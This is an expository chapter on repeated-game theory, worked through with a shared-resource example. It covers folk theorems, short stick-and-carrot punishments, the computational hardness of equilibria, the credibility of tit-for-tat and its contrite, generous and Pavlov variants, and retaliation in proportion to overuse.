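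Here the reward only reduces the patience required, but in some games punishment does not work without a reward. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, point out that a player may lose more by punishing than by being punished, in which case the threat of becoming the next target is too weak to make that player punish. A permanent bonus is strong enough if players are patient. The punishment lasts a fixed number of rounds, which limits the punisher's total loss, but the value of the bonus keeps growing as δ approaches 1. A bonus of 100 a round is worth 900 at δ = 0.9, 9,900 at δ = 0.99 and almost 100,000 at δ = 0.999.

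The bonus must exclude the offender, or the punishment would be a weaker deterrent. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for n players therefore adds the premise of *full dimensionality*, which means that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. This makes it possible to raise one player's payoff without raising another's. Under this condition, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff are possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. Users of a shared resource meet the condition because they can shift units from one user to another.

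The general proof has the same three stages as the example. The players keep to the agreement until someone breaks it. The others then hold the offender to its minmax payoff for enough rounds to cancel its gain. After that, all the players switch permanently to a pattern of play that gives everyone except the offender a small bonus. Anyone who departs from the plan at any stage becomes the new target.

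Punishment is harder to enforce when punishers have to randomize, as in matching pennies. The others can see which action a punisher took but not whether it chose at random, so a punisher might simply take whichever action suits it best. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by making the later bonus depend on the actions taken during the punishment. A punisher whose action gave it a lower payoff gets a larger bonus, just large enough to leave it indifferent between the actions.

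Requiring punishments to be credible need not narrow the range of outcomes. In their 1990 paper, Fudenberg and Maskin give conditions under which subgame-perfect and Nash equilibria yield the same set of payoffs for every δ above a certain level below 1. One condition is that every combination of payoffs slightly above and below the minmax point is feasible, which makes it possible to reward punishers generously while giving the offender almost nothing.

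### A game in which nobody can be singled out

Fudenberg and Maskin use a three-player game to show that the theorem can fail without full dimensionality. Ray's lecture notes *Repeated Games* (2006) give the payoffs. Each player chooses A or B. If all three make the same choice, each gets 1, and otherwise each gets 0. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minmax payoff is 0. An average payoff of 0.1 is feasible and above the minmax, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives less than 0.25, however patient the players are.

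To see why, suppose each player chooses A with some probability and B otherwise. Two of the three players must then each choose the same action at least half the time. If the third player also chooses that action, it matches both of them at least a quarter of the time. So in every round, whatever the plan, at least one player can secure an expected payoff of 0.25.

Now let w be the lowest payoff in any equilibrium. A player who departs from that equilibrium in the first round can get at least 0.25 at once and at least w a round afterwards. For the equilibrium to hold, this must not be an improvement:

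w ≥ 0.25(1 − δ) + δw

This simplifies to w ≥ 0.25. The players cannot do worse because their payoffs are always equal, so any punishment hurts the punishers as much as the offender, and any reward for punishing would also reward the offender. The earlier theorem for players who do not discount still applies to this game, so the result at δ = 1 differs from the result for δ just below 1.

The exception is narrow. Manea reports that Abreu, Dutta and Smith later replaced full dimensionality with the weaker condition that no two players have payoffs that always rise and fall together in fixed proportion. For games that fail even this condition, Benoît and Krishna use a higher floor introduced by Wen. The floor is higher because a player with the same interests as the target can also defend them both. In the game with A and B, it rises from 0 to 0.25, and the folk theorem holds for payoffs above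 it.

### Short, harsh punishments

The constructions so far require high patience, and there are infinitely many possible punishments. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that players can ignore most of these punishments. A *simple* strategy profile consists of one path for the agreement and one punishment path for each player. Whenever a player departs from the current path, the group switches to the start of that player's punishment path, regardless of what the player did, when, or how often it had departed before. Abreu proved that, as long as players do not randomize, for every path of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain, some simple profile can sustain it too.

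With discounting, each player has a worst equilibrium, the one that gives that player the lowest payoff. If any credible punishment deters a player's offence, switching to that player's worst equilibrium deters it too, so the group can use the same punishment for all of that player's offences. In Abreu's words, there is "no need to 'make the punishment fit the crime.'" If a player tries to escape its punishment, the punishment starts again from the beginning.

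A short punishment shows how much this can achieve in the running example. Both users take 30 until someone departs from the plan, then take 50 each for one round and go back to 30. If anyone departs from the punishment, both users repeat it.

In the punishment round, total use is 100 and each unit is worth 20, so each user earns 1,000. A user who takes 45 instead of 30 gains 225 now but earns 1,000 instead of 1,800 in the next round. It keeps to the agreement if

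225 ≤ 800δ

During the punishment, the best reply to a partner who takes 50 is to take 35, which earns 1,225 instead of 1,000. The gain is again 225, but taking 35 restarts the punishment, so the user earns 1,000 instead of 1,800 in the next round. The second condition is therefore the same as the first, and both hold if δ is at least 9/32, or about 0.28, compared with 0.53 for grim trigger.

The short punishment works better for impatient users because the whole loss comes in the next round. At δ = 0.3, the present value of losing 800 in the next round is 240, which is more than the temptation of 225, while that of losing 200 in every later round is only 86. Users with this δ could sustain a cut of 5.5 units each under grim trigger, but they can sustain the full 10 under the short punishment.

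The two conditions coincide because the temptation to depart from a common level of use depends only on how far that level is from 40, and 50 is as far above 40 as 30 is below. A milder punishment level, such as 48, would deter less, while a harsher one, such as 52, would give users a stronger reason to avoid carrying it out. *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, Abreu's 1986 paper on identical firms, gives the general result that if all firms must act alike, the most effective punishment has this two-part form, known as stick and carrot. In a passage reproduced in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010), Abreu adds that the best punishments that treat firms differently are more complicated, and that he could not describe them as fully.

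Even a simple punishment of that kind lowers the required δ below 0.28. Suppose that after a breach, the offender takes 30 and its partner takes 60 in every later round. The offender earns 900 a round and cannot do better, since 30 is its best reply to 60. The partner earns 1,800, as much as under the agreement. It could earn 2,025 for one round by dropping to 45, but the two would then swap roles and it would earn 900 a round after that. The arrangement is subgame-perfect if δ is at least 0.2.

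| What follows a breach of the 30-unit agreement | Threshold | Credible? |
|---|---|---|
| Both take 40 for ever (grim trigger) | 0.53 | Yes |
| Both take 50 for one round, then 30 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Offender takes 30 and partner 60 for ever | 0.20 | Yes |
| Partner takes 120 for ever | 0.11 | No |

Ray works through an example of Abreu's with three levels of output and finds the same order. The threshold is 0.63 with grim trigger, 0.60 with one round of high output by both firms, and 0.53 when the punishment singles out the offender.

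These figures depend on what happens when use is extremely high. MIT OpenCourseWare assumes that a price cannot fall below zero, so a firm with no costs breaks even when it floods the market. If the resource worked the same way, both users could take 120 for one round after a breach. Neither could gain by taking less, and full restraint would require a δ of only 0.125.

All these punishments depend on each user seeing exactly what the other took. A user who takes 31 units by mistake sets off the same response as one who takes 45. Both users also lose 800 in the round at 50 units, so they would both gain by agreeing to skip it. Subgame perfection does not account for such an agreement.

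### Overuse is an equilibrium too

The folk theorems show that self-interested users can restrain themselves without a court. They do not show that users will, because taking 40 each in every round is still an equilibrium. More patience adds other equilibria without removing this one.

Patience also makes possible some outcomes that are worse than the outcome of a single round. Suppose two users have settled on 50 each, earning 1,000 a round, and treat any departure as an offence. If one cuts its use to 35, it earns 1,225 in that round, but from then on it must take 30 while its partner takes 60, which earns it 900 a round. If δ is at least 0.69, this threat keeps both users from cutting back, although the same kind of threat can also enforce restraint. Ray makes the same point about firms, which can sustain a price so high that they would all profit from lowering it together. He describes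 the folk theorem as a negative result because a theory meant to explain cooperation ends up "explaining too much."

Benoît and Krishna likewise call the set of equilibrium outcomes "essentially unrestricted." For two very patient resource users, the theorem rules out only payoffs below zero. It is consistent with a fishery where everyone holds back and with one where nobody does, so observing either doesn't test it. Testing it requires checking something more specific, such as whether restraint fails when users become less patient, or whether users respond to overuse as a particular strategy prescribes.

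The theorems also do not explain how users come to expect the same equilibrium. Suppose two users both play grim trigger, but one believes they agreed on 30 each, while the other believes they agreed on 32 for itself and 28 for its partner. In the first round they take 30 and 32. Each sees the other exceed its share, so both take 40 in every later round. Either agreement would have been stable if both users had understood it the same way.

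Aumann suggests that people usually get these strategies from norms that evolve over many generations, through genes or imitation, rather than by deliberate choice. The norms that survive tend to be equilibria. This could explain how people follow an equilibrium without working it out, but it does not show that the equilibrium is a good one.

Limiting what players can remember would reduce the number of equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which restates the folk theorem in the terms of machine learning, attributes the variety of outcomes to strategies that depend on history. If players cannot respond to the past at all, only one-round equilibria remain. But removing memory rules out retaliation as well as the unwanted outcomes, so it can't single out restraint.

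Doubts about a partner's motives do not determine a single outcome either. A slight suspicion that the partner is playing tit-for-tat can prolong cooperation in a game with a known end, but Fudenberg and Maskin proved that suspicions of other strategies lead to other outcomes. In a long enough two-player game, a theorist can obtain almost any payoffs above the minmax by choosing which strategy the players suspect, even if its probability is arbitrarily small. Predicting restraint this way therefore requires knowing which unusual strategies people suspect their partners might play.

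### The difficulty of computing an equilibrium

Another objection is that players might not be able to work out such an equilibrium. In a single round, finding a Nash equilibrium can be very hard when each player has many possible actions. Computer scientists have shown that the problem is complete for a class called PPAD, which means that a fast general method for it would also yield fast methods for a range of other problems believed to have none. In repeated games with two players, the folk theorem offers a way around this. The players can pick any schedule of actions that gives everyone a high enough payoff, then compute the minmax punishments. Borgs and colleagues credit Littman and Stone with a fast algorithm for doing this.

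For three players, Borgs and colleagues proved that even approximating the minmax payoff is NP-hard, so a fast method for approximating it would also solve many well-known search problems quickly. Their proof turns a map-colouring puzzle into a game. Two players each name a point on a network and one of three colours for it, while the third tries to guess a point that one of them named. The third player also wins if the other two give the same point different colours or give neighbouring points the same colour. The two can hold the third player to the lowest payoff only by choosing points at random and colouring them consistently, which requires a valid colouring of the whole network. Finding how low they can push the third player's payoff therefore also determines whether such a colouring exists.

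They then showed that players can't avoid the difficulty by using another kind of equilibrium. Their proof adds a third player, the kibitzer, to any two-player game. The kibitzer picks one of the other two and names an action that player should have taken instead. That player pays the kibitzer whatever it would have gained by switching. All three can guarantee themselves at least zero, and the payoffs always sum to zero, so in equilibrium the kibitzer must gain nothing. That is possible only if the original two are playing a one-round equilibrium. Anyone who could quickly find an equilibrium of the repeated three-player game could therefore quickly find one for the original game.

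These results are about the hardest games of each type. The resource example needs no search, because the others can hold any one user to zero by taking 120 units between them, however many users there are. But Borgs and colleagues prove that finding the minmax payoff is also intractable in general for traffic on a network, where each user chooses a route and delays depend on how many others use the same links. A group that shares a road network may have no practical way to work out the harshest threat against one of its members, though it may not need the harshest one.

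Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute the conclusion drawn from it, arguing that if computing power is limited, it is limited for offenders too. Borgs and colleagues require that no departure from the plan be profitable, even one that no real player could compute, and they don't let players store private information between rounds. Halpern and colleagues consider only departures that a player could compute in reasonable time, and they let players keep a limited memory. If secure public-key encryption exists, these changes allow an efficient algorithm to find an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by departing from the plan.

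The players start by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. If one of them departs from it, the others use their next moves to exchange encrypted messages, with one action standing for 0 and another for 1. The offender can see these messages but cannot read them, so the others can agree on a secret random number. They use it to coordinate their later actions, which look random to the offender. This coordination makes the punishment easier to compute. Borgs and colleagues assume that punishers randomize independently, but when punishers can randomize together, a standard method called linear programming quickly finds the best punishment.

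To make the threats credible as well, Halpern and colleagues limit the length of the punishment and have the players change their encryption keys regularly, so that nobody can gain much by guessing one. The algorithm removes the computational obstacle under these assumptions, but every player must already follow the same fixed sequence and the same code. Users would still have to agree on whether their shares are 30 and 30 or 28 and 32.

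## Tit-for-tat and its credibility

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The strategy needs no agreed punishment paths or secret codes. In the helping game, a player who refuses once loses one round of help, and gets help again the round after going back to helping. Two patient players who both follow this rule have no reason to be the first to refuse. But once one of them has refused, even by accident, the other would usually do better to keep helping than to retaliate.

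### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes both and reruns the second. Entrants submitted programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that cooperated at random half the time. Programs scored 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. These scores are the payoffs of the resource game with a choice of 30 or 40 units, minus 1,500 and then divided by 100.

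Tit-for-tat had the highest average score among the 14 entries in the first tournament and among the 63 in the second, where entrants no longer knew how long a match would last. It could never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defected only after the opponent had. Axelrod credited its success to the fact that it never defected first, retaliated at once, returned to cooperation as soon as the opponent did, and was easy to understand.

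Tit-for-tat's original win was partly luck. Knight and colleagues reran the tournament 25,000 times with the surviving code, and tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which resembles tit-for-tat but has ways of escaping endless retaliation, won 31%. When each move had a 1% chance of being reversed, Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. When 209 newer strategies joined the field, it placed 16th, the highest of the original entries.

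The other entries also suited tit-for-tat. Programs in the second tournament cooperated 75% of the time, and many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first and had designed their programs to cooperate with it. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed data from the first tournament and concluded that tit-for-tat's success depends on the tournament's design, the payoffs and the criterion for winning. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of setting.

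A tournament between computer programs cannot show whether the threat in tit-for-tat is credible, because the programs retaliate automatically, whereas a self-interested player could decide not to retaliate when the time comes.

### When neither player wants to defect first

A tit-for-tat partner copies the player's last move, so in each round the player faces a partner who is about to either cooperate or defect. The player can get the best possible result by always making the same move in the same situation. That leaves three plans to compare at the start: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defecting and cooperating.

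Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. A player who always defects gets T once and P from then on, just as it would against grim trigger, so the same condition deters it:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

A player who alternates gains T − R in one round and loses R − S in the next. This is no better than cooperating if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

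Two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium if δ meets both conditions. In the helping game, T is 3, R is 2, P is 0 and S is −1, so both conditions require δ to be at least 1/3.

The second condition can be stricter than the first. In the resource game with a choice of 30 or 40 units, grim trigger requires a δ of at least 0.5 and tit-for-tat requires at least 0.67. At δ = 0.6, a user who alternates between taking 40 and 30 units against a tit-for-tat partner earns a discounted average of about 1,812 per round, compared with 1,800 for restraint. The partner forgives as soon as the offender holds back once, so the user can exploit the partner's restraint repeatedly, whereas under grim trigger it could do so only once.

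### Why the retaliation is not credible

Suppose that Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat in the helping game, and Ann refuses once by mistake while Ben helps. In the next round, Ben copies Ann's refusal and Ann copies Ben's help. In the round after that, Ann refuses and Ben helps, and they keep alternating like this forever. Each gets 3 in one round and −1 in the next, which averages 1 per round instead of the 2 they would each get if both kept helping.

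Whether Ben would want to start this depends on what he would get by overlooking Ann's refusal. If he helps anyway, both help from then on. He gets 2 instead of 3 in that round and 2 instead of −1 in the next, and these differences repeat every two rounds forever. Retaliating is therefore worthwhile only if 1 ≥ 3δ, that is, if δ ≤ 1/3. At δ = 0.9, Ben's payoffs have a present value of about 11 if he retaliates and 20 if he overlooks the refusal.

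To follow the rule, Ann must instead help after her refusal, while Ben refuses. If she does, her payoffs alternate between −1 and 3, starting with −1. If she refuses, both refuse forever and she gets 0. Helping is worthwhile only if 3δ ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 1/3.

There are two other histories to check. After both players have helped, continuing to help requires a δ of at least 1/3, as before. After both have refused, they keep refusing under the rule. A player who instead helps once gets −1 and then 3 in alternation, so refusing is best only if δ is at most 1/3. Tit-for-tat is therefore subgame-perfect in the helping game only when δ is exactly 1/3. The course chapter *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* works through the same four cases with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and finds that δ must be exactly 1/2.

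Against a tit-for-tat partner, helping lowers a player's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round, whatever happened before. If 3δ is more than 1, the player wants to help every time, even when tit-for-tat calls for retaliation, and if it is less than 1, the player never wants to help. Tit-for-tat requires a player to help in some rounds and retaliate in others, and a player is willing to do both only when indifferent between them, which happens when 3δ equals 1.

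With most payoffs, there is not even one such value. In the resource game with a choice of 30 or 40, users who have both taken 30 will keep doing so only if δ is at least 2/3, and users who have both taken 40 will keep doing so only if δ is at most 1/4, so no discount factor meets both conditions.

When two tit-for-tat players are alternating, the next mistake is equally likely to restore mutual help or to start mutual refusal. A mistake in either of those states leads back to alternation. Over a long game without discounting, the pair spends a quarter of its time helping, half alternating and a quarter refusing. The average payoff is (R + S + T + P)/4 (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997, *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*). In the helping game this is 1, half the payoff of mutual help. Rarer mistakes make each phase last longer but do not raise the average.

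### Strategies that look only at the other player

The failure extends beyond tit-for-tat. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied *reactive* strategies, in which a player's move depends only on the other player's past moves, however far back they go. They proved that if neither player randomizes, one player's strategy is reactive (whether or not the other's is), and the pair of strategies remains subgame-perfect as the other player's discount factor varies over some range, however narrow, then both players defect in every round after every history.

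The proof compares two histories in which Ben has made the same moves but Ann has made different ones. If Ann's strategy is reactive, it depends only on Ben's moves, so she will follow the same plan from then on in both histories. Ben must then earn the same in both, or he would not be giving his best reply in the one where he earns less.

Under tit-for-tat, if Ben has just helped, he can expect 2 in every round if Ann helped too, but alternating payoffs of 3 and −1 if she refused. These two streams have the same present value only when the discount factor δ is 1/3. To have the same present value over a whole range of discount factors, they would have to match round by round. Each of the four outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma gives Ben a different payoff, so the moves would have to match as well. Ann's past behaviour would then have no effect on what follows, so she would never have a reason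 to cooperate, and as a result neither would Ben.

Kalai and colleagues also worked out which payoffs make tit-for-tat subgame-perfect. If mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, defecting alone must be worth exactly 1/(1 − δ) and cooperating alone −δ/(1 − δ). They call such an equilibrium "accidental" because it depends on the payoffs happening to match the players' patience, and they reject it as a reasonable solution. Even a slight change in an interest rate, or in the chance that the relationship will continue, would destroy it. They extend the argument to a wider class of games, in which two players who each react only to the other must play a one-round equilibrium in every round.

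The objection is strong because the rule is supposed to work for users whose exact patience nobody knows. It also points to a remedy, which is to let players take their own past moves into account. Grim trigger does this, but its naive version, in which users ignore their own offences, is reactive and fails.

### Keeping track of who started it

In the echo between Ann and Ben, each treats the other's retaliation as a new offence. *Contrite tit-for-tat*, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, avoids this by giving each player a good or bad *standing*. Both start in good standing, and a player who helps is always in good standing afterwards. Refusing puts a player in bad standing, unless the player was in good standing and the partner was in bad standing. The strategy is to help unless one is in good standing and one's partner is in bad standing.

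If Ann now refuses by mistake, she loses her good standing. In the next round she helps and Ben refuses, but he keeps his good standing because her earlier refusal justified his. Both are then in good standing, and both help again in the following round. Boerlijst and colleagues contrast this with tit-for-tat, where the same mistake starts a long series of retaliations.

The single-deviation check in the helping game has four cases:

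- **Both in good standing.** A player who refuses gains 1 now. In the next round it must help while its partner refuses, so it gets −1 instead of 2. Helping is best if δ is at least 1/3.
- **Only the partner in bad standing.** Refusing brings 3 and helping brings 2. Both players will be in good standing afterwards whichever the player chooses, so it is always better to retaliate.
- **Only the player itself in bad standing.** Refusing saves the cost of 1, but the player stays in bad standing and gets −1 instead of 2 in the next round. Helping is best if δ is at least 1/3.
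- **Both in bad standing.** Both should help. A player who refuses gains 1 and loses 3 a round later, so the condition is again a δ of at least 1/3.

Contrite tit-for-tat is therefore subgame-perfect whenever δ is at least 1/3, the same condition that makes tit-for-tat a Nash equilibrium. Retaliation is credible because the offender helps during it, so the retaliator gains immediately. In the resource game with two choices, the same check gives a threshold of 2/3. After a breach, the offender returns to 30 for one round while its partner takes 40.

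The strategy repairs mistaken actions but not mistaken perceptions, because it depends on both players agreeing about what happened. Suppose both help, but Ben wrongly believes that Ann refused. In the next round he refuses, thinking he has cause. Ann knows she helped, so she regards his refusal as an offence and refuses in the following round. Ben believes he is in good standing, so he treats her refusal as a fresh offence. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the two then take turns refusing, just as tit-for-tat players do.

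*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes another repair, in which a player that notices its own mistake switches from copying its partner's last move to doing the opposite. If it continues until both have cooperated, cooperation returns three rounds after the mistake. The strategy is a Nash equilibrium in the limit as mistakes become rare, but it too requires players to know what they did wrong.

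### Forgiving at random

*Generous tit-for-tat* needs no record of who started it. A player always returns help, but it also helps with some probability q after a refusal. In the helping game, where help costs c and brings the partner b, a refusal saves c and reduces the chance of help in the next round from 1 to q. Refusing does not pay if c ≤ δb(1 − q), so the highest safe rate of forgiveness is

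q = 1 − c/(δb)

Without discounting, this becomes 1 − c/b, or 2/3 when c = 1 and b = 3. At δ = 0.9 it is 0.63, and at δ = 1/3 it falls to zero, which gives plain tit-for-tat.

For other prisoner's dilemmas without discounting, q must not exceed the smaller of two numbers:

1 − (T − R)/(R − S)  and  (R − P)/(T − P)

The first removes the gain from defecting once, and the second removes the gain from defecting forever. With Axelrod's payoffs, they are 1/3 and 1/2, and the smaller is the 1/3 that Boerlijst and colleagues report.

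An echo soon dies out under this rule. When q is 2/3, each refusal has a one-in-three chance of provoking another, so a single mistake leads to half a further refusal on average. With Axelrod's payoffs, q can be at most 1/3, and at that value a mistake leads to two further refusals on average. The rule works the same way after a mistaken action as after a mistaken perception, because the player doesn't need to know which occurred in order to forgive.

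Generosity only partly solves the problem of credibility. If q is below the highest safe rate, a player strictly prefers to help after every history and would not want to retaliate. If q equals that rate, helping and refusing are equally good after every history, so the strategy is subgame-perfect. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues does not rule this out, since players randomize and can choose q to suit their δ. *Reactive Strategies* (2021) describes earlier work by Dutta and Siconolfi on a class of such equilibria. The incentives in these equilibria are weak, however. Boerlijst and colleagues remark that players using similar strategies have no reason either to change what they do or to keep doing it.

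A fourth strategy, *win-stay, lose-shift* (also known as Pavlov), responds to both players' moves without using standing. A player cooperates if both made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After a mistaken refusal, both players refuse once and then both help. They recover from a misperception in a similar way. In the helping game, a player who refuses on purpose gains 1 in that round but gets 0 instead of 2 in the next, so Pavlov is subgame-perfect if δ is at least 1/2. With Axelrod's payoffs it fails at every δ below 1, because the offender loses no more in the single round of mutual defection than it gained by defecting.

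| Strategy | Credible in the helping game | Recovers from a mistaken action | Recovers from a mistaken perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Only at δ = 1/3 | No | No |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | δ of at least 1/3 | Yes | No |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Only if q = 1 − 1/(3δ) | Yes | Yes |
| Pavlov | δ of at least 1/2 | Yes | Yes |

### Success without credibility

Plain tit-for-tat has an evolutionary defence. Subgame perfection assumes that players reconsider their plans whenever something unexpected happens. If they instead get their rules through genes or imitation, as Aumann suggests, a rule spreads if it earns higher payoffs in the situations that arise. If tit-for-tat players never make mistakes, they never have to retaliate against each other, so their payoffs are no lower even though retaliation would be a bad choice.

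Mistakes undermine this defence because they lead to the histories in which tit-for-tat performs badly. In a long helping game with rare mistakes, a player who always helps earns nearly 2 per round from a tit-for-tat partner, while two tit-for-tat players earn about 1 each. More lenient strategies can therefore spread among tit-for-tat players. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, proved that when mistakes are always possible, a strategy can resist every invader if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. A modified tit-for-tat and unconditional defection both meet this condition. So when mistakes happen, evolution favours something close to the credibility that this defence was meant to make unnecessary.

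Simulations support this. Boerlijst and colleagues let strategies compete in populations that began with only defectors, with occasional mistakes in action. They kept Axelrod's payoffs except for the temptation to defect. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over in 79 of 100 runs when the temptation was 5.5 and in 71 of 100 when it was 3.5. Pavlov and its variants won 20 runs at the lower temptation and none at the higher. The simulations favored contrite strategies, since every player always knew everyone's standing.

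Contrite tit-for-tat and Pavlov can do this because players take their own last move into account. Strategies that depend on both players' last moves are called *memory-one* strategies, and reactive strategies that use only the last round are a special case. Nowak and Sigmund drew attention to the wider class in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), when Pavlov unexpectedly did well in their evolutionary simulations. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) finds that when both players learn from the rewards they receive, the only deterministic memory-one strategies that can be stable are Pavlov, grim trigger and unconditional defection, which rules out tit-for-tat.

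Tit-for-tat may still matter as a way out of general defection. Against a partner who never helps, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while two tit-for-tat players each gain 2 in every round. A small cluster of them can therefore spread among defectors. According to Boerlijst and colleagues, contrite players can spread just as well, but generous players and Pavlov players do poorly because they keep helping partners who never help them.

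Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, finds the same first step in a much larger set of simulations. Individuals play an endlessly repeated game, sometimes copy someone who earned more, and occasionally switch to a random strategy. Populations of defectors last until strategies resembling tit-for-tat appear and spread. Cooperation usually ends when these players drift towards leniency, which lets defectors return. In populations of 100, this cycle keeps cooperation low when helpers give up a large share of what the other player gains. In populations of 1,000 where new strategies appear often, the variety of strategies slows the drift, and players cooperate nearly all the time even when helpers give up 95% of what the other player gains. Earlier studies had mostly used small populations or rarely introduced new strategies, and found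 that cooperation required helpers to give up little. These simulations count future rounds fully, so they don't test how much patience cooperation needs.

Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, return to players who look only at the other's last move. They also leave out discounting and require only Nash equilibrium. They identify every such strategy that is a best reply to itself in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to both payoffs, as in the helping game. In the helping game, these strategies fall into three groups. In the first, players always return help and forgive at most 2/3 of refusals, so they end up helping each other. In the second, they never forgive a refusal and return help at most 1/3 of the time, so they end up refusing. In the third, help raises the chance of help in return by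 exactly 1/3, which makes every reply equally good.

Lesigang and colleagues then simulated a game with a third option, a smaller favour that takes less from the giver and benefits the recipient less. Strategies that settled on one or two actions arose more often and lasted longer than those that kept using all three.

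## Retaliation in proportion to the overuse

Under tit-for-tat, every refusal draws the same response, but users of a shared resource can take one unit too many or fifteen, and their partners can adjust the response to the size of the overuse. Grim trigger punishes any overuse equally. If a user takes 31 units by mistake instead of 30, it gains 29 and its partner loses 30, but both then take 40 forever. At δ = 0.9, that lowers their combined payoff by 3,600 in present value. In *Global Dynamics in Repeated Games with Additively Separable Payoffs*, Kamihigashi and Furusawa (2010) consider it a disadvantage that such strategies punish small deviations as harshly as large ones. Abreu's short punishments have the same drawback.

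Under proportional retaliation, the response grows continuously with the overuse. Suppose the partner answers the extra unit by taking 1.11 extra units in the next round, and then both return to 30. The offender loses 33 in that round and the partner gains 32. The slip reduces their combined payoff by only about 2 over the two rounds, because most of what one loses goes to the other.

### The response rate that deters

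The response rate m is the number of extra units with which a retaliator answers each unit of overuse. When both users take 30, each unit is worth 60. A user who takes slightly more gains 60 for each extra unit but loses 30, because the extra use lowers the value of the 30 units it already takes. The net gain is 30 per unit. If the partner takes an extra unit in the next round, the offender's 30 units each lose 1 in value, which costs it 30. Overuse therefore doesn't pay if

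30 ≤ δ × 30m

so m must be at least 1/δ. That is 1.11 at δ = 0.9 and 2 at δ = 0.5.

A rate that deters small overuse also deters large overuse. The gain from taking e extra units, 30e − e², grows more slowly as e rises, while the loss, 30δme, grows in proportion to e. At δ = 0.9 and m = 1.11, a user who takes 45 units gains 225 and then loses 450 in present value. Overusing again during the retaliation doesn't help, since extra units are worth less when the partner is taking more.

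This calculation assumes that the offender returns to 30 while its partner retaliates, and that nobody counts the retaliation as overuse.

The obvious rule is to match overuse unit for unit, but with m = 1 the threat is slightly too weak to sustain 30 each at any δ below 1. It can sustain a more modest agreement. If both users take x units, a little overuse gains 120 − 3x per unit, and each unit of retaliation costs x. The required rate is

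m ≥ (120 − 3x)/(δx)

With m = 1, x must therefore be at least 120/(3 + δ), which is 30.8 units at δ = 0.9 and 34.3 units at δ = 0.5.

| Each user takes | Rate needed at δ = 0.9 | Rate needed at δ = 0.5 | Each user earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 1,800 |
| 32 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 1,792 |
| 34 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 1,768 |
| 36 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 1,728 |
| 38 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1,672 |

Unit-for-unit matching at δ = 0.5 gives each user 1,763 a round, achieving 82% of the possible gain over the baseline. Grim trigger would give them 1,799, so if nobody ever overuses the resource, each user gets 36 less a round under the milder threat.

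A retaliator can also spread its response over several rounds. At δ = 0.9, it can answer each unit of overuse with 0.58 units in each of the next two rounds instead of 1.11 units in the next round alone.

### Larger groups

With n users at the joint optimum, each takes 60/n units. A small overuse gains the offender 60(n − 1)/n per unit, and each unit that the others add in response reduces the offender's payoff by 60/n. The others must therefore add at least (n − 1)/δ units in total for each unit of overuse, which is 1/δ per user whatever the size of the group.

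In a group of ten with δ = 0.9, if one member takes one extra unit, the others retaliate by taking ten more between them. The offender's payoff in the round of retaliation falls from 360 to 300. Each retaliator gets 356, slightly less than under the agreement, but would get less still by staying at 6 units while the others retaliate. If the overuse is 6 units, the retaliation brings total use to 120 and nobody earns anything.

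Large groups also face a limit that two users don't. An offender can choose to take nothing during the retaliation, so it loses at most its usual 360 a round. At δ = 0.9, losing 360 in the next round has a present value of 324, which is less than the 729 that a user gains from the most profitable overuse. A single round of retaliation therefore deters small breaches but not the largest ones. To deter those, the group would have to retaliate for at least three rounds.

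### Rules that look only at the rival's last use

A self-interested user has reason to carry out the retaliation when there are only two users, because it loses nothing at first. If the offender has gone back to 30, the retaliator's best reply is 45, so it gains from each extra unit it takes, up to 15 units. The danger is that it will take more than the overuse justifies, or that the offender will treat the response as a new offence.

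If both users answer every excess at a rate of 1.11, each reply is larger than the one before. One extra unit leads to replies of 1.11 and then 1.23 units, and the 22nd reply is more than 10 units. If they had agreed on 32 units each, a rate of 0.83 would be enough to deter overuse, and the replies would shrink. Agreements slightly short of the optimum are more stable in this respect, and the users lose only 8 a round.

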